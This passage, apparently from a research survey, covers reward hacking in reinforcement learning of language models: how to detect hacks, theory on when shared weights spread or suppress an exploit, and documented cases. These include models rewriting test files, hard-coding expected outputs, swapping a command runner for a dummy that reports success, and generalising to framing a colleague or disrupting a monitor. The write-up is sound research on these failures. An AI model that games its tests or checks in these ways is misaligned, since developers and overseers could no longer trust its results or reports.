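| Monitor that reads the reasoning | about 40% | about 10% |

The researchers also used the fingerprints to choose training data. They sampled responses from a partly trained model, kept those that passed the verifier, filtered out likely hacks and trained on the rest. Accuracy on mathematics without help from the hidden answers reached 37.1%, compared with 32.0% when they chose passing responses at random. Training on prompts without the hidden answers gave 48.4%, so filtering recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

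Confined exploits are hard for this method to detect. Detection got worse once more than 90% of responses were hacks, because k-means tends to form clusters of similar size. A batch where only 2% of responses are hacks is also unbalanced, so k-means would probably divide the honest responses by subject or length instead. Applying k-means only to prompts with unusually large gains would produce a more even mix of hacks and honest responses.

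### Showing the judge several rollouts at once

Language models also find hacks more easily when they can compare rollouts. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces a test of 517 programming conversations, 249 of them without hacks. The best model, GPT-5.2, had a detection score of 45% when it saw one conversation at a time and 63% when it saw them in groups. For most models, going from one conversation to five helped much more than going from five to ten.

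Performance also improved as the share of honest conversations in a group rose from 25% to 90%. This helps in detecting confined exploits, because honest rollouts are easy to find. But a group drawn at random from the whole run would usually contain no hack. A better group would include several rollouts from a suspicious stratum and several from similar prompts outside it. The test conversations were written by another language model to illustrate particular hacks, so the scores may not match those for hacks that arise in training.

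### Testing a suspected stratum

All these searches can turn up groups that stand out only by chance, because checking many splits carries the same risk of false alarms as checking many environments. An engineer who tries 1,000 ways of selecting 100 prompts, such as by wording, tools or file types, will typically find one with an apparent rise in pass rate of about 0.11, even if no true pass rate has changed. Automatic clustering makes this harder to correct for, because it considers too many possible groups to count.

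The simplest protection is to search in one set of prompts and test in another. Eyuboglu and colleagues and Bissoto and colleagues both split their data this way. The engineer should write the stratum down as a rule before looking at the second set, for example "the container includes commits made after the task's starting version". If ten candidates survive the search, the test needs to correct for only ten comparisons, and a threshold of about 2.6 standard errors is enough. New rollouts on the original prompts would be a weaker test because they could repeat an accident in the choice of prompts. The engineer should also use the rule to select the new prompts, since Johnson and colleagues found that a description can fit a cluster well and still be wrong about the wider group.

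Fresh data from the same verifier can confirm that the pass rate rose in the stratum, but not that the model is hacking. To test for hacking, the team can remove the suspected feature and rerun the same prompts. In the sanitised version of SWE-Bench-Pro, for example, the working files were identical and only the future history was missing. Wang, Joshi and colleagues replaced the correct hidden answer with a wrong one, which is a stricter test than deleting it because a model that copies will give the wrong answer, while one that solves the problem can still get it right.

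This test needs little data. If removing the feature cuts the pass rate in the stratum from 0.95 to 0.20, 20 prompts with each version show a difference of nearly seven standard errors. The team should also run the starting model on both versions. That model rarely used the exploit, so its pass rate should hardly change. If that rate also drops sharply, the patch has probably broken something that honest solutions need.

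A suspicious action doesn't always raise an agent's score. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes a programming agent that tried to find fixes with git commands, which the developers blocked throughout training. When they allowed the commands in a later test, the agent's score fell slightly. The developers suggest that it had never learned to use them effectively. Counting its git commands would therefore have overstated how much it gained from hacking. The commands might still have caused harm if they had been allowed during training, when the agent could have learned to use them.

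## When shared parameters spread a local hack and when they suppress it

The hypothetical run trains one set of weights on 200 environments. Each time the trainer rewards the exploit in a flawed environment, it also slightly changes what the model does in the 196 sound ones, which can lead the model to try the exploit everywhere. But if the exploit fails in the sound environments, training there makes the model less likely to use it, including in the flawed ones. Li and colleagues studied which effect is stronger, using the same small multiplication model in which the drift in pooled shares appeared.

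### Training as a filter

Their starting point is the idealised training that multiplies the odds of acceptance on each prompt by the same factor. It follows from maximising the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model, because the best possible policy then has a known form:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

With rewards of 0 and 1, the factor is exp(1/β). The ratios between accepted responses to a prompt stay the same, so the share of them that are hacks doesn't change.

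The formula for a prompt contains only the verdicts on responses to that prompt, so a flaw in one environment does not affect any other. Li and colleagues call this kind of training a filter and use it as their null model. If training were a pure filter, the hacked share averaged over prompts would equal its value in the reference model.

Real trainers don't jump to this optimum. They take many small gradient steps, often with no KL penalty. Even if each prompt had its own separate parameters, such steps would not preserve the ratio between two accepted responses. In the simplest case, where every response has a free parameter, plain policy gradient changes the ratio at the rate

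d/dt log(π₁ / π₂) = (π₁ − π₂) × (1 − V) / N

where π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities of the two responses, V is the pass rate on the prompt and N is the number of prompts. The more common response pulls ahead, and the effect fades as the pass rate approaches 1. This drift still depends on only one prompt. Prompts affect one another only when they share weights.

### How other prompts push on a wrong answer

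Li and colleagues analyse that interaction with a formula from earlier work on fine-tuning, which Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, had adapted to reinforcement learning. For very small steps, the log-probability of response y to prompt x changes at the rate

d/dt log π(y | x) = (1 / N) × Σ over x′ of Cov[ r(x′, y′), K((x, y), (x′, y′)) ]

Here x′ runs over all training prompts, and y′ is a response the model samples on x′. K is the dot product of the gradients of log π(y | x) and log π(y′ | x′). It is positive when a small step that makes y′ more likely on x′ also makes y more likely on x.

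The covariance measures whether the verifier tends to accept the responses on x′ that have a high K. Training on x′ raises the probability of y on x if the verifier tends to accept those responses, and lowers it if the verifier tends to reject them. The term where x′ = x is the ordinary update from that prompt. The other terms come from sharing parameters and are zero if each prompt has its own weights.

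The sum becomes much simpler for a single wrong answer h that the model gives on several prompts. Suppose that changes carry over only between identical answers, with strength κ. Leaving out the factor 1 / N, prompt x′ then contributes

+κ × π(h | x′) × (1 − V(x′)) if the verifier accepts h there

−κ × π(h | x′) × V(x′) if the verifier rejects h there

Each prompt where the verifier accepts the hack h makes h more likely on all the others, while each prompt where it rejects h makes h less likely, because a rejected answer scores below the average reward. This suppression is strongest on prompts the model usually passes, where a failure is furthest below average. If the model never gives h on a prompt, that prompt has no effect on h.

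### The threshold

If the pass rate V is the same on every prompt, these contributions add up to a simple rule. The wrong answer gets a net upward push when

(weight of h on accepting prompts) / (weight of h on all prompts) > V

where a prompt's weight is κ × π(h | x′), and an accepting prompt is one where the verifier accepts h. If all the weights are equal, the left side is the universality of h, the share of prompts whose verifier accepts it.

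Consider ten prompts, with κ = 1 throughout, where the verifier accepts h on two and rejects it on eight.

| How often the model gives h | Pass rate | Push from the two accepting prompts | Push from the eight rejecting prompts | Net push | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% on every prompt | 0.5 | +0.10 | −0.40 | −0.30 | 0.20 |
| 10% where accepted, 1% elsewhere | 0.5 | +0.10 | −0.04 | +0.06 | 0.71 |
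| 10% where accepted, 1% elsewhere | 0.8 | +0.04 | −0.064 | −0.024 | 0.71 |

The verifier has the same flaw in all three rows. In the first, training suppresses h because the model often gives h where h fails. In the second, training amplifies h because the model gives it mostly where it works. In the third, the model has become better at the task, which raises the threshold above the weighted share. A wrong answer can therefore spread early in training and recede later.

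The rule doesn't depend on the verifier's false-positive rate. If the verifier accepted more kinds of wrong answer on each prompt, it would look worse in an audit, but this push on h would stay the same. Even when the net push is upward, the hacked share may not rise, because training also reinforces the correct answer and h has to grow faster than the correct answer does.

### The multiplication experiment

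Each of the 64 prompts was a multiplication of two digits from 2 to 9, and the model answered with one of the 100 strings from 00 to 99. On each prompt, the verifier accepted the right answer and one designated wrong string. Li and colleagues varied how many prompts shared the same wrong string, from one to all 64. The false-positive rate was always 1 in 99, so only the universality changed.

The policy was a two-layer transformer with about 100,000 parameters. Before reinforcement learning, it learned by imitation to give the right answer 44% of the time. The imitation data contained a few of the designated wrong strings, which produced an initial hacked share of 0.128. Reinforcement learning then ran for 400 steps, with ten random seeds in each condition. Li and colleagues reported the smallest learning rate that brought the verifier's reward within 0.001 of the best result. An engineer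 could choose this rate without knowing the right answers.

When each prompt had its own wrong string, the hacked share fell to 0.025 and true accuracy reached 97.4%. When all 64 prompts shared one, the hacked share ended at 0.160 and true accuracy at 84.0%. On average, each doubling of the number of prompts sharing a wrong string added about 0.018 to the final hacked share. Assigning the prompts to groups at random gave a similar pattern, so the effect doesn't depend on neighbouring problems sharing an error.

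To check that sharing was the cause, Li and colleagues gave every prompt its own copy of the transformer, starting from the same checkpoint. The increase per doubling was then 0.002, indistinguishable from zero, compared with 0.021 in matched runs with a shared model. Even when all 64 prompts had the same wrong string, the copies' hacked share fell by 0.09 and their accuracy was 95.9%. A simpler control, with a separate table of probabilities for each prompt, also showed almost no dependence on universality.

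### Learning rates and seeds

Whether the hacked share rises or falls during reinforcement learning depends on the learning rate. The table gives the average change from the start of reinforcement learning. Adam is a common optimiser that, unlike plain gradient descent, rescales each update. The GRPO runs sampled eight rollouts per prompt, and the others used exact averages over all 100 answers.

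| Method | Learning rate | Wrong string accepted on one prompt | Wrong string accepted on all 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| Adam | 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| Adam | 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| Adam | 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |
| GRPO | 0.0003 | −0.102 | −0.032 |
| GRPO | 0.001 | −0.098 | +0.623 |
| GRPO | 0.003 | −0.077 | +0.869 |
| Plain gradient descent | 0.3 | −0.077 | +0.867 |
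| Plain gradient descent | 1 | +0.153 | +0.771 |

In every row, the hacked share ends higher when all the prompts accept the same wrong string. But whether or not they accept the same string, the hacked share falls with small steps and rises with large ones. The table omits the largest learning rates tested for Adam and plain gradient descent, where training broke down.

The 0.160 is an average of ten seeds that ended between 0.02 and 0.56. Their median was 0.11, which is below the starting value, and without the highest run the average would also be about 0.11. At that learning rate, the experiment therefore shows that sharing suppresses a wrong answer accepted on one prompt, but not that it amplifies one accepted on every prompt. The evidence for amplification comes from the next higher learning rate, where the hacked share rose in all ten seeds.

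A KL penalty makes training behave more like a filter, which was harmful here. When a wrong string was accepted on only one prompt, a penalty of β = 0.3 kept the hacked share at its starting level and reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. Without the penalty, the shared parameters would have suppressed the hack.

### Where the model already makes the mistake

In the main experiment, the imitation data contained each wrong string only on the prompts where the verifier would later accept it. The model therefore gave a string accepted on a single prompt about 3.3% of the time on that prompt and 0.5% of the time on other prompts. In another experiment by Li and colleagues, the starting model gave one wrong string about equally often on every prompt, and they changed only which prompts the verifier accepted it on.

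The table compares the two starting models. Each figure is the share of the wrong string's probability that falls on accepting prompts, with κ = 1 throughout.

| Prompts that accept the string | Universality | Mistake concentrated where accepted | Mistake spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

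When the mistake was spread evenly across prompts, sharing parameters suppressed the string at every universality below 1, even when half the prompts accepted it. The hacked share instead rose gradually with universality when the mistake was concentrated. The threshold implies this difference, because in the concentrated case the string already had little probability on the prompts that rejected it, so training on them could do little to suppress it.

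The threshold is only a rough guide to what happens on a particular prompt. Li and colleagues compared it with the exact influence of other prompts at several points in training. A version that used the measured weights predicted the direction correctly for 93% of averages over prompts but only 70% of individual prompts. A version that used raw universality got 71% and 53%, so it was little better than chance on individual prompts. The rule includes only the influence between identical answers, and other influences were about as large.

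Still, universality mattered more than the number of errors in the verifier. In an experiment that varied both eightfold, universality explained 43% of the variation in how the log-odds of hacking changed, and the false-positive rate explained 12%. In a related comparison, removing a universal error improved accuracy more than removing an equal number of scattered errors.

### Hack bias and leakage

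Moya and colleagues derived a second growth condition, which sorts responses by kind instead of by prompt. Each response belongs to the correct ones (G), the hacks (H) or the rejected ones (N). For each group, s is the gradient of the log of the group's total probability, which is the direction in weight space that makes the group more likely. If p is the pass rate and q the hacked share, the log-odds z = log(q / (1 − q)) change at the rate

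dz/dt = p(1 − p) × [ (s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q × |s_H − s_G|² ]

The hacked share grows when the expression in square brackets is positive.

The term with q is the hack bias. The trainer reinforces whatever the verifier accepts, so hacks influence the update in proportion to their share of accepted responses. This term is never negative and grows as hacks become more common.

The other term is correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive if the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct responses. For example, a model that learns to explore a code repository more thoroughly may fix more bugs, but may also come across leaked fixes even more often. Leakage can also be negative, and the hacked share falls if it is negative enough to outweigh the hack bias.

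The simplest case has one prompt, one response of each kind and a free parameter for each response. Leakage is then −1 and hack bias is 2q, so the hacked share grows only when q is above ½, meaning the hack is more common than the correct answer. This matches the drift within a single prompt described earlier.

The two growth conditions are consistent. If the model also tries the exploit in environments where it fails, those attempts are rejected responses, so s_N moves closer to s_H. If the two are identical, leakage equals −|s_H − s_G|², which outweighs the hack bias whenever q is below 1. This is another form of the downward push from prompts that reject the exploit.

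Moya and colleagues, by contrast, pool the hacked share over all prompts, so it can also rise just because hard prompts begin to supply more of the accepted answers. Their condition describes only the current moment in training and assumes exact gradients and a fixed verifier that never rejects a correct answer.

Experiments with larger models suggest that a hack's association with correct work does matter. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters to add and subtract decimals. The verifier accepted any response that contained a chosen word, whatever the prompt. When the word was "Certainly", the models put it at the start of mostly correct solutions, and accuracy levelled off below that of normal training. When it was "python", the models wrote code-like text followed by a made-up output, and accuracy fell almost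 to zero.

They then tried many three-word phrases in the 7-billion-parameter model and calculated whether responses with each phrase were truly correct more or less often than average. Rare phrases that went with correct answers still became common, but those that went with wrong answers became rarer, even though the verifier accepted them on every prompt.

The fading phrases show why Li and colleagues' threshold is not enough on its own. With a universality of 1, identical answers always make each other more likely. But this effect is proportional to how often the model uses the phrase, so other influences can easily outweigh it when the phrase is rare. An exploit that resembles failed work may die out before it becomes common enough to sustain itself.

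### Shared strategies in large models

Prompts influence one another in large models. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) makes the general point that updates on one problem inevitably affect others when they share parameters. Tomihari measured how similar a model's internal features are across different samples. The average cosine similarity (1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.61 in a model with 2.8 billion parameters and 0.66 in one with 3 billion.

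If no two features point in opposing directions, one part of each update favours the rewarded word over every other word in every context. Rewarding a git command in one environment would then make git commands slightly more likely everywhere. Another part of the update depends on the context, and Tomihari argues that effective learning relies on this part.

Whole prompts can also help or hinder one another. In *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) say that two prompts interfere negatively if a small step that raises the pass rate on one lowers it on the other. They studied honest performance and showed that training a model to succeed at least once in k attempts can make it worse at succeeding in a single attempt, because this objective gives a prompt with pass rate p the weight k(1 − p)^(k − 1), which is largest when p is low.

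With k = 8, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.05 gets about 90 times the weight of one with a pass rate of 0.50. If a flawed environment is very hard to solve honestly, such an objective would make it reinforce an exploit much more strongly, at least until the exploit raised the pass rate.

Deciding what counts as the same wrong answer is harder. In the multiplication experiment, a shared error was an identical two-digit string. An agent that looks for an answer file uses the same strategy in each environment, but the paths, commands and file contents differ. If the gradients for those responses point in similar directions, the universality of the strategy is what matters.

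Some evidence suggests that hacks on different tasks partly share an internal representation. When Wang and colleagues clustered responses by gradient, hacks on different mathematics problems formed a recognisable group at the earliest checkpoints, before hacking became dominant at around step 20. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) used steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. Vectors derived from coding tasks also reduced hacking on questions in ordinary language, after the researchers adjusted the thresholds for the new domain. Neither result measures how strongly training on an exploit in one environment changes its probability in another.

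Li and colleagues suggest that universality may explain why earlier studies disagree about whether training amplifies hacking. Training did not increase the share of rewarded errors in Zhang's programming tasks, where the wrong programs that passed the tests were specific to each task. All 55 wrong programs in the largest category of error were different.

At the other extreme, *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used number puzzles in which the model could edit the test file so that any answer passed. One 7-billion-parameter model was first trained to imitate examples, about 1.2% of which contained cheating. Reinforcement learning then brought its hacking rate to 96%.

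The explanation is plausible but untested, since nobody has estimated universality in either study. It also doesn't explain some results. Zhang found that errors mostly persisted at their original level, whereas the multiplication experiment suggests they should decline. And one 8-billion-parameter model that Khalifa and colleagues trained hardly ever hacked, although the exploit worked on every puzzle, so a universal exploit doesn't guarantee that a model will use it.

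One reason to expect less suppression in large models than in the multiplication experiment is that a failed attempt at an exploit may lose very little reward. A wrong answer to a multiplication problem forfeits the whole reward, but an agent that looks for an answer file and finds none can still do the task properly.

Suppose that in the hypothetical run the agent sometimes begins by searching for such a file, equally often in every environment, and that all prompts influence one another equally. In the flawed 2% of prompts, rollouts with a search always pass, which is 0.80 above those prompts' average pass rate of 0.20. This pushes the frequency of searching up by an amount proportional to 0.02 × 0.80 = 0.016. In the other 98%, searching wastes time and lowers the pass rate by some amount c, which pushes the frequency down in proportion to 0.98 × c. The two effects balance when c is about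 0.016. If searching lowers the pass rate in the sound environments by less than about 1.6 percentage points, it will spread to all of them, although it helps in only four environments.

The other reason is that a capable model may learn to recognise where an exploit works. If it uses the exploit only when it sees an answer file, nearly all of the exploit's probability falls on accepting prompts, so the weighted share is close to 1 even if those prompts are rare.

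In the hypothetical run, the model initially uses the exploit in 1% of rollouts in the flawed environments. If all prompts influence one another equally, the upward push on the exploit is 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.00016. Suppose the sound environments have an average pass rate of 0.50 and failed exploit attempts forfeit the whole reward. If the model uses the exploit in a share e of rollouts there, the downward push is 0.98 × e × 0.50, which exceeds the upward push only when e is above about 0.03%. Prompts in the same environment probably influence one another more than prompts in different ones, which would favour the exploit further. Such an exploit could dominate its own environments without spreading to others, and the whole-run averages would barely change.

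Li and colleagues propose measuring the weighted share in a real language model from the gradients on individual prompts, starting with Zhang's published rollouts. If a team can already recognise an exploit, it can roughly estimate the share by counting the exploit's uses in each environment and treating all prompts as equally connected. The count has to include rejected rollouts because failed attempts produce the downward push.

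## Documented cases of hacking that spread from a narrow subset

A behaviour that earns reward on a few tasks can spread to others in several ways. The model uses the same weights for every task. Developers may train later models on responses that contain the behaviour. The model may also learn a broader habit, such as looking for shortcuts, and apply it to tasks with quite different flaws.

An increase in a hack on tasks where training never rewarded it is stronger evidence of spread than finding the hack in several environments, because a model could have learned it separately in each one. The models in *Maco-RL*, for example, could have found the leftover solutions separately in each environment and benchmark. The same is true of a family of hacks that Zarov and colleagues fixed in 15 environments, where the model had to build software from scratch but used existing programs instead. In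 one case, a server supposedly written in Rust launched a Python server.

### Creature words in one chat personality

In November 2025, ChatGPT users complained that OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.1, was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few of its answers asked for the check to include them. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody found this especially alarming.

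Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found them concentrated in responses that used Nerdy, an optional personality whose system prompt asked for playful language and enthusiasm for science. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so its responses contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

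A prompt that asks for playfulness could explain part of that concentration. To find out whether training had contributed, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to search responses generated during reinforcement learning. It compared responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that didn't:

uplift = mean reward with a creature word − mean reward without one

Comparing responses to the same task controls for differences between tasks. If fantasy stories mention goblins more often and earn higher rewards than tax questions, responses containing "goblin" would earn more on average across all tasks even if the grader ignored the word. Group-relative training also compares responses to the same prompt, so if the responses that use a word earn higher rewards within that comparison, training tends to make the word more common.

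The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets, it scored responses containing creature words higher than those without them. A reward unaffected by creature words would do so in about half.

The comparison held the task fixed but not the style, so the grader may have been rewarding a generally more playful style in the responses with goblins. A stricter test would replace "goblin" with an ordinary noun and rescore the response. But training would make the word more common whether the grader rewarded the word or the style, because training reinforces everything in a high-scoring response.

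### How the words left the personality

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but OpenAI found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without that prompt.

A shift common to all contexts would produce an equal relative rise. If training adds a constant δ to the model's score for a word in every context, it multiplies the word's odds by exp(δ) in every context, and a rare word's probability by almost the same factor. This fits Tomihari's account of how shared features can spread a rewarded word, though OpenAI didn't test the mechanism.

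The same relative rise can still produce very different absolute rises. Suppose goblin mentions double, from 7.8 to 15.6 per hundred responses with the Nerdy prompt and from 0.1 to 0.2 without it. These rates are hypothetical, but they match the reported shares. A user with the Nerdy prompt would notice the change quickly, while other users would see one extra mention per thousand responses.

OpenAI remarked that a bug in a model usually shows up as a falling evaluation score or a spiking training metric that points back to a specific change. This one appeared without either. The doubling in the example could escape notice in aggregate metrics because it would require an average KL of only about 0.001 nats per response, if training prompts had the same mix as ChatGPT's traffic and no response mentioned a goblin twice. People found the problem by reading responses, and OpenAI could locate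 it because each response had a personality label.

### Reused training data

OpenAI also described a loop that could carry the habit into later models. Playful responses earn more reward, and some of them contain a creature word, so the word becomes more common in the model's rollouts. Developers then use some of those rollouts for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. The next model starts out more likely to use the word.

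GPT-5.5 provides some evidence for this loop. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI excluded GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with both words. It also found other overused creatures, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

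This doesn't establish how much of the rise came from reused data. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI found the cause, so its own reinforcement learning may also have included the faulty reward. Separating the two effects would take one training run with the reward but without the creature-word examples, and another with the examples but without the reward. OpenAI reported neither run, and it later changed both the reward and the data.

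### A reward hack or a rewarded habit

The goblins were a reward hack in a limited sense. OpenAI wanted a playful, knowledgeable personality, and responses could score higher by including a particular kind of metaphor. To the extent that the grader favoured the word "goblin" itself, the model was rewarded for something its developers hadn't asked for.

But the model was still doing its task, unlike a fake sorting function, which does nothing useful once its stored outputs are removed. An explanation of photosynthesis still explains photosynthesis without the goblin, and checking whether the answers were correct would have found nothing wrong. "Verbal tic" is a better description. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines the term as a recurrent expression or pattern "only weakly tied to local communicative need".

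A failed exploit usually lowers reward, so tasks where a wrong answer fails can suppress it, as Li and colleagues found. Mentioning a goblin in an ordinary answer probably barely lowers reward, so other tasks had little reason to reduce the word's use. The case shows that a behaviour rewarded in one small part of training can spread widely when it barely lowers reward elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about an exploit that ruins the answer wherever it fails.

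### A trace of cheating in the demonstrations

Khalifa and colleagues studied the reuse of training data more directly with Countdown-Code, their number puzzles with an editable test file. In each puzzle, the model must combine several numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. It receives a solution file and a test file and returns both. The training reward depends on whether the returned test accepts the returned solution. A separate check, which never affects training, compares the solution with the original puzzle. A response counts as a hack if it passes the returned test but fails the separate check.

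The demonstrations came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which made about 16,000 attempts. When it couldn't find a solution, it sometimes rewrote the test to accept anything. Khalifa and colleagues kept the 15,599 attempts that passed, as developers commonly do when they prepare such data. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, were hacks. The filter couldn't remove them because it relied on the test that o4-mini had rewritten.

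Khalifa and colleagues first ran reinforcement learning without the demonstrations on eight open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and only two learned to hack. They then trained the other six on the demonstrations and repeated the reinforcement learning. The results below are for five of those six, from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families.

| Model | Reinforcement learning alone | After the demonstrations |
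|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | did not learn to hack | over 96% hacks |
| Qwen3-8B | did not learn to hack | over 96% |
| Qwen3-4B | did not learn to hack | under 20% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | did not learn to hack | under 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | did not learn to hack | near zero |

A control run confirms that the cheating examples caused the difference in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Without those examples, and with everything else unchanged, hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly.

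This model also seems to have learned a particular method from the examples. It rewrote the test in almost all of its hacks, as o4-mini had. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which discovered hacking without demonstrations, changed the target number to one it could reach and never edited the test.

The proportion of cheating examples can matter more than their number. In another experiment, each model was trained on 2,000 demonstrations, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Llama-3.2-3B ended up hacking about 80% of the time in all three cases. It had stayed under 20% with the original data, which contained about twice as many hacks as the 100 in the 5% set. The smaller datasets also had far fewer honest solutions, which may have left the model less able to earn reward honestly and so increased the advantage of hacking.

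In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure with Qwen3-8B. After the demonstrations, 4.7% of its responses were hacks. At that rate, about a third of groups of eight rollouts contain at least one hack, which is enough for the trainer to reinforce. Reinforcement learning then taught the model to replace the test with a trivial one in most of its responses. In two of three runs, performance on an unhackable version of the puzzles also fell well below that of the original model.

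These experiments show that a small flaw in one stage of training can dominate the next. The exploit worked on every puzzle, so they don't show a hack spreading from a few reinforcement learning tasks.

### From puzzles to ordinary programming

Khalifa and colleagues also tested whether the habit carried over to two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and the harder LeetCodeDataset. The models could see only up to three of the tests for each problem. A language model judged whether each solution that passed the visible tests was a hack, such as one that returned the expected outputs for just those inputs.

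| Model | HumanEval, earlier stage | HumanEval, after reinforcement learning | LeetCodeDataset, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% (original model) | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% (original model) | 38% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3% (after demonstrations) | 17% | 10% |

The rates count only solutions that passed the visible tests, so they could rise if the model produced fewer honest solutions. That alone is unlikely to explain the largest increases, because the number of honest solutions would have to fall by about 95% to raise the share from 3% to 38% with no additional hacks. When Khalifa and colleagues penalised hacks during puzzle training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate fell to as low as 15% on HumanEval and 3% on LeetCodeDataset, which also suggests that the rewarded hacking caused the increases.

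The models had mostly learned to rewrite the test on the puzzles, but on HumanEval they wrote the expected outputs into their solutions. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had generalised a disposition to exploit the reward rather than one technique. The change of technique suggests something broader than a memorised edit, but the HumanEval prompt closely resembled the puzzle prompt. It presented the same two files, asked for edited versions of both, and stated that the model would be rewarded only if the test passed. Transfer to tasks that look less like the training tasks could be much weaker.

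### How far hacking generalises across coding tasks

The idea that hacking can carry over between tasks predates RLVR. *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* reported that GPT-3.5 Turbo hacked 2.6 times as often on held-out datasets after training on hackable ones with expert iteration, which repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own highest-scoring responses. In later experiments with open models, the amount of transfer varied widely between model families.

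EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an earlier stage of the project with 26 kinds of exploit, when it had about 750 programming problems. EleutherAI first tried reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models, mainly those with 8 and 14 billion parameters, which barely learned to hack unless explicitly prompted to. In one run, a measure of hacking rose about five times more slowly than the reward, and many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at a solution with bugs that the tests missed.

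EleutherAI then fine-tuned several models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit, and tested them on the other 13 kinds. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS 20B still exploited the checker in about 25% of cases, but Qwen 3 32B did so in under 5%.

This is compatible with Qwen3-8B's 96% hacking rate in Countdown-Code, because that model began hacking only after it had seen demonstrations, and one method worked on every puzzle. EleutherAI's problems required different exploits, so success on one did less to reinforce the method needed for the next. Qwen3-8B also showed the least transfer to HumanEval of the three models tested.

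An experiment published in June 2026 used a much wider variety of training tasks. The researchers trained GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on many hackable coding environments. No single exploit worked in every environment, and the models received no documents or hints describing the exploits. Both models learned to hack. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and in one environment it replaced the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reported success.

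The hacking carried over only partly to new tasks. Both models attempted hacks more often on several held-out tests, especially those that resembled the training tasks or made the scoring method obvious. In one test, where the task was to get more processors than the rules allowed, GPT-OSS also found a different exploit, doing the calculations before the timer started. But in a maze task, the models rarely looked for the file that computed the reward, although they could exploit it when they did. They often stopped after trying the first exploit they came up with.

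The researchers concluded that the models had acquired a set of tricks and a mild preference for using them, not a general drive to seek reward. The uneven results fit this conclusion better, since a strong general drive should have raised hacking on nearly all the tests. But almost all the training tasks involved software engineering, Kimi was hard to train, and a small penalty on long responses may have discouraged exploration. A longer or more varied run might have produced a more general habit.

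In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained the smaller GPT-OSS 20b on a subset of the same environments and found a similar pattern. The model's hacking rate rose from 3% to 38% on short programming problems from ImpossibleBench, where no honest solution can pass. It rose only slightly on repairs to larger code repositories and on School of Reward Hacks, a set of tasks introduced in *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, in which the user describes an exploitable way of grading the answer. The user might ask for a thank-you note and say that the score depends on how often words like "grateful" appear.

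The same team also gave GPT-OSS 20b character training before the hackable tasks. The training used documents, examples and reinforcement learning to teach the model a written constitution, with rules such as never gaming an evaluation. The character-trained models still learned to hack in code, but they then hacked about half as often on School of Reward Hacks as the model without character training.

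Good behaviour didn't transfer reliably either. In some runs, questions about the constitution, including ones about not gaming a metric, made up about a quarter of the training. Rewarding good answers to them didn't reduce hacking in the coding tasks, so a model can learn to answer questions about cheating honestly while it learns to cheat at coding.

### From hacking to broader misalignment

Some researchers have looked for emergent misalignment, a much wider spread in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model deceptive or harmful in unrelated situations. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to hack its production coding environments became misaligned in this way. Golechha and colleagues tried to reproduce the result with open models and public tools.

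The experiments used two versions of Olmo 3, a model family with public training data, and two GPT-OSS models. In one setting, the prompt described three loopholes and told the model not to use them. In another, the model first learned about the loopholes from roughly 70,000 synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and blog posts. All four models learned to hack under most training settings when given the prompt, but only the Olmo models did when given just the documents.

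The table shows some of the most misaligned runs. A strict judge counted only clear cases, such as strategic deception or deliberate harm.

| Model and source of information | Average misalignment | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
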